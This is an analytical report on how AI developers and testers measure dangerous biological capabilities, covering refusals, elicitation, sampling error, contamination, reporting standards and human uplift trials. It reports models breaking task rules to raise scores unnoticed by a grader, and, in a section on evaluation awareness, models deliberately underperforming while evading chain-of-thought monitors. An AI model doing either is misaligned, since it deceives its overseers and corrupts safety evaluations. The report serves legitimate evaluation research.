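Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Outside testing often has to start before training ends, so testers may work with a checkpoint that customers never use. SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, and the later one scored 53.2% on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the same test, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%. The April checkpoint had refused 4.9% of the questions, but excluding those would raise its score by less than three points. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences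 between the checkpoint and the released model, or from changes in how SecureBio ran the test.

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it reported the highest score that any snapshot reached on each automated biology test. This makes sense for a company that wants an upper estimate of what its model can do, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and a rival that tests only one snapshot won't have its score raised in this way. If five snapshots are equally able and each score has a standard error of one point, the best score will average about 1.2 points above the true value.

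Readers can't always tell which snapshot of a model produced a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic writes in the summary of its risk evaluations that it ran all of them on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but later reports that several scores on tests relevant to known weapons came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, because refusals had lowered the results. It doesn't specify which snapshot scored 58% on VCT.

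### Refusals

A refusal can leave a model without a score on a task it is able to do well. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol a task about evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. The helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", did better than any model SecureBio had previously tested. The version OpenAI planned to release refused the task. The two versions share nearly all their training, so the refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

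When a model refuses only some of the questions, the tester can count each refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out. Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions and answers 70% of the rest correctly. Its score is 45.5% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if they are left out. The lower figure describes what a user would get from the model with its safeguards on, while the higher one is usually a better guide to its ability.

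Excluding refusals creates a different problem when a model refuses many questions. When SecureBio excluded them on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, only two models outscored GPT-5.5's 64.7%. One of them, Claude Opus 4, refused more than 90% of the test. Its score is therefore based on a small and probably unrepresentative set of questions, since a model is most likely to refuse the ones that look most dangerous.

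It can be hard to decide what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task, offered a harmless alternative, and then did enough of the original task to earn points. On one planning task, every run contained a statement of refusal, so excluding refusals would have left nothing to score. To address this, SecureBio reports results for some of its tests both with and without refusals. It also separates the model's own refusals from those of OpenAI's content filter, which OpenAI had switched off for the assessment.

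A helpful-only model, which has its safeguards removed, avoids most of these problems, but few developers reported using one in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only two of seven companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, described such tests. Anthropic observed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though the company did not think this affected its conclusions.

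### Prompts, tools and computing budget

Tools matter most when a task requires something a language model does badly without them. One part of LAB-Bench asks questions about figures from biology papers, and Opus 4.5 scored 69.2% on it with a tool that let it crop the images to look closely at one area. Anthropic usually supplied search tools on tests of knowledge, but not on LAB-Bench. Someone comparing Opus 4.5 with another developer's model would need to know that it had the cropping tool but no search tools.

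The software around a model can also affect its score. SecureBio's main results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from runs inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but SecureBio also reported that the model scored about 54% on VCT without Codex. If SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 without Codex too, the 54% is the fairer figure to compare with GPT-5.5's 52.0%.

Aggressive elicitation can also make a score too high. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, the model had to make code run faster without using certain shortcuts. The testing software repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more. This often led Opus 4.5 to break the rules, and the automatic grader did not detect it. Anthropic concluded that the high scores reflected both skill and a willingness to ignore instructions, and stopped relying on two versions of the test.

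The computing budget alone can have a large effect on scores. Folkerts and colleagues found that raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% on TLO, the simulated attack on a corporate network. A gain of that size would take a model from ten of the 32 steps to about 16.

This makes it risky to rule out a capability on a small token budget, because an attacker can pay for more tokens. It also complicates comparisons between models, especially now that many have settings for how long they think before answering. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at a setting called "xhigh". Another model tested at a lower setting might score worse only because it did less reasoning on each question. Testers can reduce the problem by reporting scores at several token budgets, which shows whether the scores were still rising at the largest one.

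### Attempts at each task

Developers also differ in how many attempts they give a model at each task. In the 2025 reports that the Future of Life Institute compared, Anthropic gave its results on hacking contests as "pass@30", the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 30 attempts. OpenAI used 12 attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, it would score about 10% with one attempt, 72% with 12 (1 − 0.9¹²) and 96% with 30.

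For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, OpenAI used "consensus@32", in which the model answers each question 32 times and only its most common answer counts. This helps the model's score on questions where it gives the right answer more often than any other, but hurts it where the model keeps making the same mistake.

The right number of attempts to allow depends on the threat. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, so success within many attempts is a reasonable measure. Someone following laboratory advice may wait weeks to learn that it was wrong, and a novice can't easily pick out one good answer among 30, so the average quality of a single answer is more relevant for laboratory advice.

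### Trials and sampling error

Running more trials, meaning repetitions of the whole test under the same rules, makes a score more precise, whereas allowing more attempts at a task changes what the score measures. A benchmark like TLO is expensive to run, so evaluators often report only five or ten trials, which leaves a wide range of uncertainty.

A 95% confidence interval gives the true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. If a model's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that it fails all ten trials is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 31%, which is the upper end of the exact interval for ten failures in ten trials. The table gives the intervals for three results.

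| Successes in ten trials | Exact 95% interval | What the result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31% | The model succeeds in a third of its attempts or more | It succeeds in one attempt out of five |
| 2 | 3 to 56% | The model can't do the task at all, or does it in most attempts by a clear margin | It succeeds very rarely, or about half the time |
| 6 | 26 to 88% | The model succeeds in a quarter of its attempts or fewer | It fails more often than it succeeds |

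Ten failures are therefore weak evidence for ruling out a capability. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and an attacker with such a model could keep trying. A tester would need 72 failures and no successes to bring the upper end of the interval below 5%. A single verified success is enough to show that the model can do the task, whatever the interval.

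The best result on TLO by July 2026 was six complete attacks in ten attempts. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank that model with confidence above one that completed two. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates would overlap between 26% and 56%. If two equally able models had eight successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as six and two would occur by chance about 17% of the time. All ten attempts also use the same simulated network, so even a precise success rate might not hold for a different one.

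SecureBio gave GPT-5.5's score on VCT as 52.0% ± 0.3% after at least ten runs. A margin that small presumably describes how much the average would change if SecureBio ran the same 322 questions again. Those questions are only a sample of virology troubleshooting, so the margin could be as wide as 5.5 points either way when the score is used to estimate how the model would do in general. The narrower margin is adequate for comparing two models on the same questions, but the wider one is more relevant to claims about what a model could do for someone in a laboratory.

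### Human scores

An expert baseline helps readers interpret a score only if the experts and the model took comparable tests. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with older Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They also noted that the VCT comparison was flawed because Gemini had picked one option for each question, while the virologists had taken the harder all-or-nothing version.

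Experts often answer only some of the questions, which is another source of error. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 above every expert except one who had answered only two questions. It is better to compare people and models on the same questions. In a bioinformatics test, experts had completed only a subset of the tasks. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored 73.7% overall and 73.2% on that subset, where the experts had scored 62.3%, so the choice of tasks made almost no difference to the model's score.

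### Leaked answers

Contamination raises a score without any gain in ability. If a model can solve 40% of a test's questions without memorisation, and has memorised a random 10% of all the answers, its expected score is 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%. The size of the error depends on how many answers leaked, which outsiders can rarely find out.

A developer can search its training data for copies of the questions, but the search may miss paraphrases and translations. A more convincing check is to write new questions after the model's training data cutoff and see whether the score drops. OpenAI did something similar after Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, building a test from 20 recent browser vulnerabilities. A test that small can expose heavy memorisation but not a slight advantage from it, because even a model that solved all 20 tasks might have a true success rate as low as 83%, the lower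 end of the exact 95% confidence interval.

Models with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic publishes the blocklist it used when it ran Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark. A blocklist doesn't affect what the model learned in training, so a careful tester also needs to check whether the model saw the answers there.

### One benchmark name, several scores

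In late 2025, four developers were reporting results labeled as VCT, or as an earlier version of it, but they were not running the same test. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google used the format with one correct option, xAI used only the questions without images, and Anthropic and OpenAI included the images. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes another use, in which the center includes a "refusal set" from VCT in a risk index where lower scores are safer.

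A score can be hard to trace. TakeoverBench, for example, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% on the VCT, rounded from the 47.71% in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic used the hardest format and reported the best result from several snapshots. TakeoverBench ranks that result alongside SecureBio's 44% for o3, although the two organisations followed different procedures. The only source it gives for checking the numbers is the original VCT paper from April 2025, which cannot include the Opus 4.5 score because Anthropic released the model seven months later.

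Secondary accounts have also given Opus 4.5 a score of about 38%. The answer format can't explain that figure, because an easier format should produce a higher score than Anthropic's. A run without search tools, or one that counted refusals as wrong, might produce a lower score. The figure may also be a copying error, since TakeoverBench lists 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unless the settings behind it are known, the 38% figure isn't usable, and 47.7% is the one to cite.

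Scores can shift even when one company tests its own models. In 2026 Anthropic updated its VCT software so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. It published results for two models under both the old and new set-ups, so readers can see the effect of the update.

| Model | First setting | Second setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | One correct option: 59% | All-or-nothing: 35% | Reed and colleagues |
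| o3 | One correct option: 59% | All-or-nothing: 44% | Reed and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's old set-up: 59% | Anthropic's new set-up: 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's old set-up: 56% | Anthropic's new set-up: 59% | Anthropic |

Opus 5 led by three points on the old set-up and trailed by four on the new one. Four points are about 13 of VCT's 322 questions. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful for its threshold on known weapons, which seems right because all these scores are more than twice the expert average of 22.1%. The differences matter more to anyone tracking progress. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the new set-up, which is slightly worse than Opus 5's score on the old set-up but three points better than its score on the new one.

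OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that graders, datasets and other details change over time, so readers should generally not compare its newest safety results directly with scores from older cards. Comparisons within a single table are safer if the developer reran the older models instead of copying their original scores.

### Models that recognise a test

These choices all rest on the assumption that the model is trying to do well. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. It may deliberately score below its real ability, which is called sandbagging. This mainly threatens rule-outs, because a low score might reflect either weakness or concealment. A high score is still good evidence of ability even if the model knows it is being tested, because it can't fake a skill it lacks unless answers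 have leaked or the grading is loose.

Researchers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions it. Anthropic published AISI's figures for a preview of Opus 4.5. When it reasoned before acting, the preview mentioned being tested in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use when AISI asked it to, so a model can evidently mention tests less without becoming worse at recognising them.

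Newer models are also better at hiding what they are doing. In adversarial tests, OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, and Astra was able to underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI also found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Because Astra was pushed to evade the monitors, these results don't show that it underperforms on its own initiative. In OpenAI's alignment tests, it was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions, though OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what those tests can establish.

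Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but the company also ranked the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without being caught. The monitoring result is therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than it would be for a model that can't conceal its reasoning.

Testers can also look for sandbagging by checking whether a model fails easy questions while solving harder ones, or whether its score is well below what its results on related tests would predict. Another check is to train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises more than that training should explain. None of these checks is conclusive, but they don't depend on the model revealing its intentions in writing.

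### What a report should contain

Readers can allow for differences in testing only if developers describe them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and they revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each criterion, a report earns one point for meeting it in full, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise.

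| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test bears on, the scores that would count for or against the capability, and a sample question with its answer |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the answer format and scoring rule, how the builders checked the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to bring out its ability |
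| Performance | The average or maximum score, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they performed, and how their test differed from the model's, or a reason for using another comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the results that would have overturned it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

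All of this information must be in a single document. A developer that leaves out the expert baseline because it is in the benchmark's original paper gets no credit for the baseline. Developers may withhold hazardous details without losing points if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them. They can also black out parts of a sample question.

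STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a badly designed benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because a clear account at least lets outsiders find the flaws.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, all published before STREAM existed. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, the whole team settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

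For 16 of 23 criteria, Reed and colleagues found at least one report that met the minimum, but no single test came close to that total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different things. Google gave confidence intervals for VCT but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could therefore make much of the improvement by copying what a competitor already does.

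All three reports failed the same seven criteria. None of the companies printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or specified what results would have changed its conclusions. The missing sample questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering biological weapons and steps towards making them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an experiment.

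Anthropic's account of VCT in September 2026 shows mixed progress by the same standard. It gives an average score with a confidence interval and the expert baseline, and it compares the two set-ups, which is the kind of alternative result STREAM calls for. It doesn't give the number of questions or runs, or describe the experts. It calls the test multiple-choice and refers readers to earlier system cards for details. The Opus 4.5 card specified the all-or-nothing format, but the 2026 card doesn't, although the choice of format had changed o3's score by 15 points.

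SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 comes closer to meeting STREAM's criteria for elicitation and performance. It gives the number of questions, the minimum number of runs, the margin of error, the thinking setting and the refusal rate. SecureBio follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent assessments, and it has published some of its reports separately from the developers whose models it tests. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and misalignment.

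Detailed reports also make mistakes easier to find. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5, which described a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the test. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test. Neither case involved a dangerous capability, but the same kinds of error can occur in any evaluation. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that scores of 0.845 and 0.912 on two long virology tasks exceeded an earlier model's 0.89 and 0.88. Readers can see that the first score is actually lower than the earlier model's only because Anthropic printed all four numbers.

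## Checking benchmark scores against trials with people

Even a carefully run and fully reported score measures only how well a model performs alone, while the thresholds for known biological weapons concern what a person could do with its help. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. Anthropic argues that developers need such trials because a quiz can't show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice. It compares the model with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative for people to reach.

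### Why a high score is harder to interpret than a low one

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and facilities, and a benchmark such as VCT covers only part of the knowledge. A low score is reassuring, but a person helped by a high-scoring model may lack the other things needed. Ho and Berg, who reviewed developers' biological tests for the research group Epoch AI, call a high score "highly ambiguous".

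Sceptics raise two objections to high scores. One concerns physical know-how, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Multiple-choice questions don't test it, and neither do trials in which people only write plans. The other is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

Ho and Berg think both objections have some merit but may be overstated. Virologists who discuss the risks don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and some unwritten know-how, such as working out why an experiment failed, isn't physical. Many people also already have access to a laboratory. Similarly, the experts Anthropic surveyed generally considered unwritten know-how important, but some thought its importance as a barrier was exaggerated.

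A model can also raise a novice's overall chance of success even if it helps with only some of the steps. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of working out a correct plan alone and a 30% chance with a model, and in both cases a 5% chance of carrying out a correct plan in the laboratory. The overall chance is still small with the model, but it triples from 0.5% to 1.5%. The gain would be smaller if the people who most need help with planning were also the least able to do the laboratory work.

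### Trials in which people write plans

Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND reported in January 2024 that teams using chatbots did not produce significantly more viable attack plans than teams with only the internet. The study tested 2023 models, so it has little bearing on current ones. OpenAI ran an uplift trial with GPT-4, and Meta ran one with Llama 3. But in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial.

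In the trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The comparison group averaged 25% ± 13%, people with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Every participant made critical mistakes.

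Anthropic had decided beforehand that a multiplier of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's multiplier was 2.53, which the company considered too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The groups were small, which supports that caution. If the ±13 points describe how much individuals varied, the average of nine people has a standard error of about four points, and the true multiplier could plausibly be from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are a margin of error on the average, the range is wider.

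Anthropic's second series of trials used a different task, in which biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons wrote a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders also counted how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these failures would make a protocol unworkable. The table combines figures from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

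| Trial | Model | Average score | Multiplier over the internet-only group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plan | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 1.53 | – |
| Acquisition plan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | – |
| Acquisition plan | Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | – |
| Virology protocol | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Virology protocol | Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
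| Virology protocol | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Virology protocol | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 6.6 |
| Virology protocol | Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 4.3 |

Opus 4 has two multipliers because it took part in both trials. On the task used to test both models, Opus 4.5 helped people slightly more than Opus 4 did. Opus 4's 2.53 comes from a different task, so comparing it with Opus 4.5's 1.97 would wrongly suggest that the newer model helped less.

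A multiplier also depends on how well people do without the model. Dividing each score by its multiplier gives about 27% for the internet-only control group in the Opus 4 protocol trial and 34% in the Opus 4.5 trial, where people had four days instead of two. Anthropic rightly compared each model with its own control group. If it had used the earlier group for both, Opus 4.5's multiplier would have been about 2.4, above the level of 2 that Anthropic had named in advance as an important signal. With a control group at 34%, even a perfect score would give a multiplier of only 2.9.

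In the trial for Mythos Preview, six people had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Everyone had 16 hours over three days. People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group, but none of them produced a complete protocol, and their best protocol had two critical failures. The model wrote five protocols by itself, which averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the average of 4.3 for the people it helped.

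For Opus 4.5, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal. It had said it might revise that threshold, and by the time of Mythos Preview it had lowered it to 1.8. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have been a warning under the old threshold, but it was well above the new one. The stricter threshold is defensible because a single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure.

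### When benchmark scores and human results diverge

Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on VCT, up from 48.3% for Opus 4.6. In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctoral training used it for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic reports that graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and it judged the results consistent with those of earlier models.

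One possible explanation is that the two tests measure different skills. VCT poses a problem that an expert has already framed, while the biologists in the trial had to choose an approach. Graders noticed that the model sometimes added detail to unworkable ideas without flagging problems. Another possible explanation is that the grading was too coarse to detect progress, since plans with one fatal gap and plans with three would both fail. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift directly.

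Results in the protocol trial, in contrast, did improve between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, as did the VCT score. Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on VCT, but people using it had about one more critical failure on average than those using Opus 4.5. This difference may be noise, since each group had ten people and the schedules differed slightly.

With Claude Mythos 5, the next model in the series, the VCT score stayed at 56%, but some of the evidence from trials with people became more worrying. Anthropic had six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, spend 16 hours designing a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist scored higher than all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have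 taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Anthropic considered this its strongest sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise. But the sample is tiny. If the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the result doesn't show that they had become better than the specialists. It is consistent with Anthropic's reading that the model had erased the specialists' advantage. No team worked without the model, so the figure of 72.5 days depends on the graders' judgement.

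Anthropic's two trials on weapons suggested that the model gave more moderate help. In the biological trial, five teams each had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps of the scenario, but none produced a plan without critical gaps. In the chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. The model still made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up.

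### Novices at the computer and in the laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices with roughly the same models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants answered questions at a computer in one study and worked in a laboratory in the other.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of biology tasks, including VCT. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computing tasks either with models or with only the internet. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

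Access to models raised the share of questions novices answered correctly from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer. On VCT, novices' accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the expert average.

This result is weaker evidence of practical help than it first appears, because the study measured scores on the benchmark itself. SecureBio had measured o3 at 43.8% on VCT, so a novice who copied its answers would probably have scored higher than the novices in the study did. The best model working alone also did better than people with models on several other tests. The study does show that novices can obtain much of a model's knowledge despite its safeguards, since about 90% of those with models gave no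 sign of difficulty getting past them.

In one long virology task, both groups received the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, where models might have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

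Laboratory trials are much rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no wet-lab experience worked with either the internet alone or the internet plus OpenAI's o1. The study uses "real uplift" to mean improvement at laboratory work, as distinct from help with knowledge.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of real uplift. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model virus production, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teachers. The staff who assessed the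 samples did not know which group each came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25, P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Ratio 1.28, P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, from a model that pools all five | – | – | Ratio 1.42, 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

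The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but the rest of the evidence suggests a modest benefit. People with models finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a planned analysis would.

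The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks, almost three times the share that did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with no benefit, or with one about as large as the 2.53 measured for people writing plans with Opus 4.

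### Why the models helped less in the laboratory

The low number of successes may explain part of the gap. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices can't make full use of expert-level answers. VCT's questions come from virologists, who know which details matter, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem, describe it, and recognise when the model's answer is wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became somewhat less confident in them, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

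The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions rely on one. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, but this doesn't rule out poor use, since people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The sceptics' explanation is that the participants lacked physical skill. This is supported by the finding that both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. Other results fit it less well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn the necessary skills from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The models helped little with assembling DNA, and often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. The problem there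 was at least partly the models' lack of knowledge, which better models could correct.

The trial does little to resolve the dispute over facilities, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials. They caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Current models are also much stronger than those in the trial, as their VCT scores show. Nobody has published a trial of comparable size with the models of late 2026.

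### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Ho and Berg published their review in June 2025, before results from either of the large novice studies were published. They found that four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they had tested their models for biological risk. Among the others, Anthropic described ten evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini.

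Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered benchmark results the only ones that outsiders could clearly interpret, but most of the benchmarks were saturated. They also corrected Anthropic, which had called VCT saturated because its models had passed the expert average. Later models have scored much higher.

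Developers described the remaining tests so briefly that readers could not check the conclusions. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests about weapons, but Ho and Berg pointed out that developers also left out harmless details, such as who carried out the expert attacks on a model.

They concluded that the evaluations did not give strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, because the tests covered a fair part of the work of building a weapon, the models had done well on them, and nobody had shown that the untested obstacles would stop an attacker. The danger was therefore plausible, and Anthropic could not rule it out.

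Their judgement depends on where the burden of proof lies. The evidence on Opus 4 would have been too weak if a developer needed proof of danger before adding safeguards, but under a policy that requires the developer to rule danger out, the same uncertainty is a reason for precaution. The later laboratory trial, in which participants could use Opus 4, makes a very large benefit to novices less likely. But an interval that reaches 2.62 would still have been a poor basis for ruling out the threshold.

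### The limits of trials

Trials with people are slow. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, about 22,600 hours across all participants, and the results appeared six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was running. Before a release, Anthropic usually runs its own trials on an earlier snapshot of the model because repeating them on the final version would take too long.

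Larger trials would help, but they need many more participants when success is rare. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Smaller trials could instead measure partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, but progress through the early steps may not lead to a finished product.

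It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block language models and the AI summaries in search results, but four of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported occasional use of AI. Participants also know which group they are in, which may affect how hard they try.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat most of these trials without Anthropic's grading rubrics and helpful-only models. Published figures can also differ between system cards. The average number of critical failures for Opus 4.5 is 5.8 in its own card and 5.6 in the card for Mythos Preview.

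Trial results also depend heavily on the judgement of a few graders. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. But it noted that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings.

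Because of these gaps, Anterola and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the evidence on biology was too thin to support a common numerical limit. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every release. Between trials, developers would have to use benchmarks to judge whether a new model is so much stronger than the one in the last trial that the trial's results no longer apply.

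## Turning a score into a threshold

A benchmark score affects a release only if someone has decided which scores matter. On VCT, experts average 22.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. A developer could set its threshold at the experts' score or at Opus 4.6's. It could also write another number into its policy, or derive a threshold from the amount of harm it is willing to risk.

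### Experts and earlier models as reference points

A threshold set at the level of human experts is easy to explain, and a developer can't move it to suit a new model. Meta's framework has a version of this threshold for cyberattack. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which compares companies' thresholds, Meta links the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network to a model's ability to reliably solve complex hacking contests at a professional level.

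Models can match experts on a test long before they can replace them. Gemini 1.5 Pro had outscored the median virologist on VCT by February 2024, 15 months before Anthropic first found that it couldn't rule out that a model had reached its threshold for known weapons. A trigger set at 22.1% would have fired for every leading model since. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level performance on VCT as a precondition for concern rather than a trigger. A model that scores below the experts isn't necessarily safe either, because a novice may gain a lot from advice that a specialist would find mediocre.

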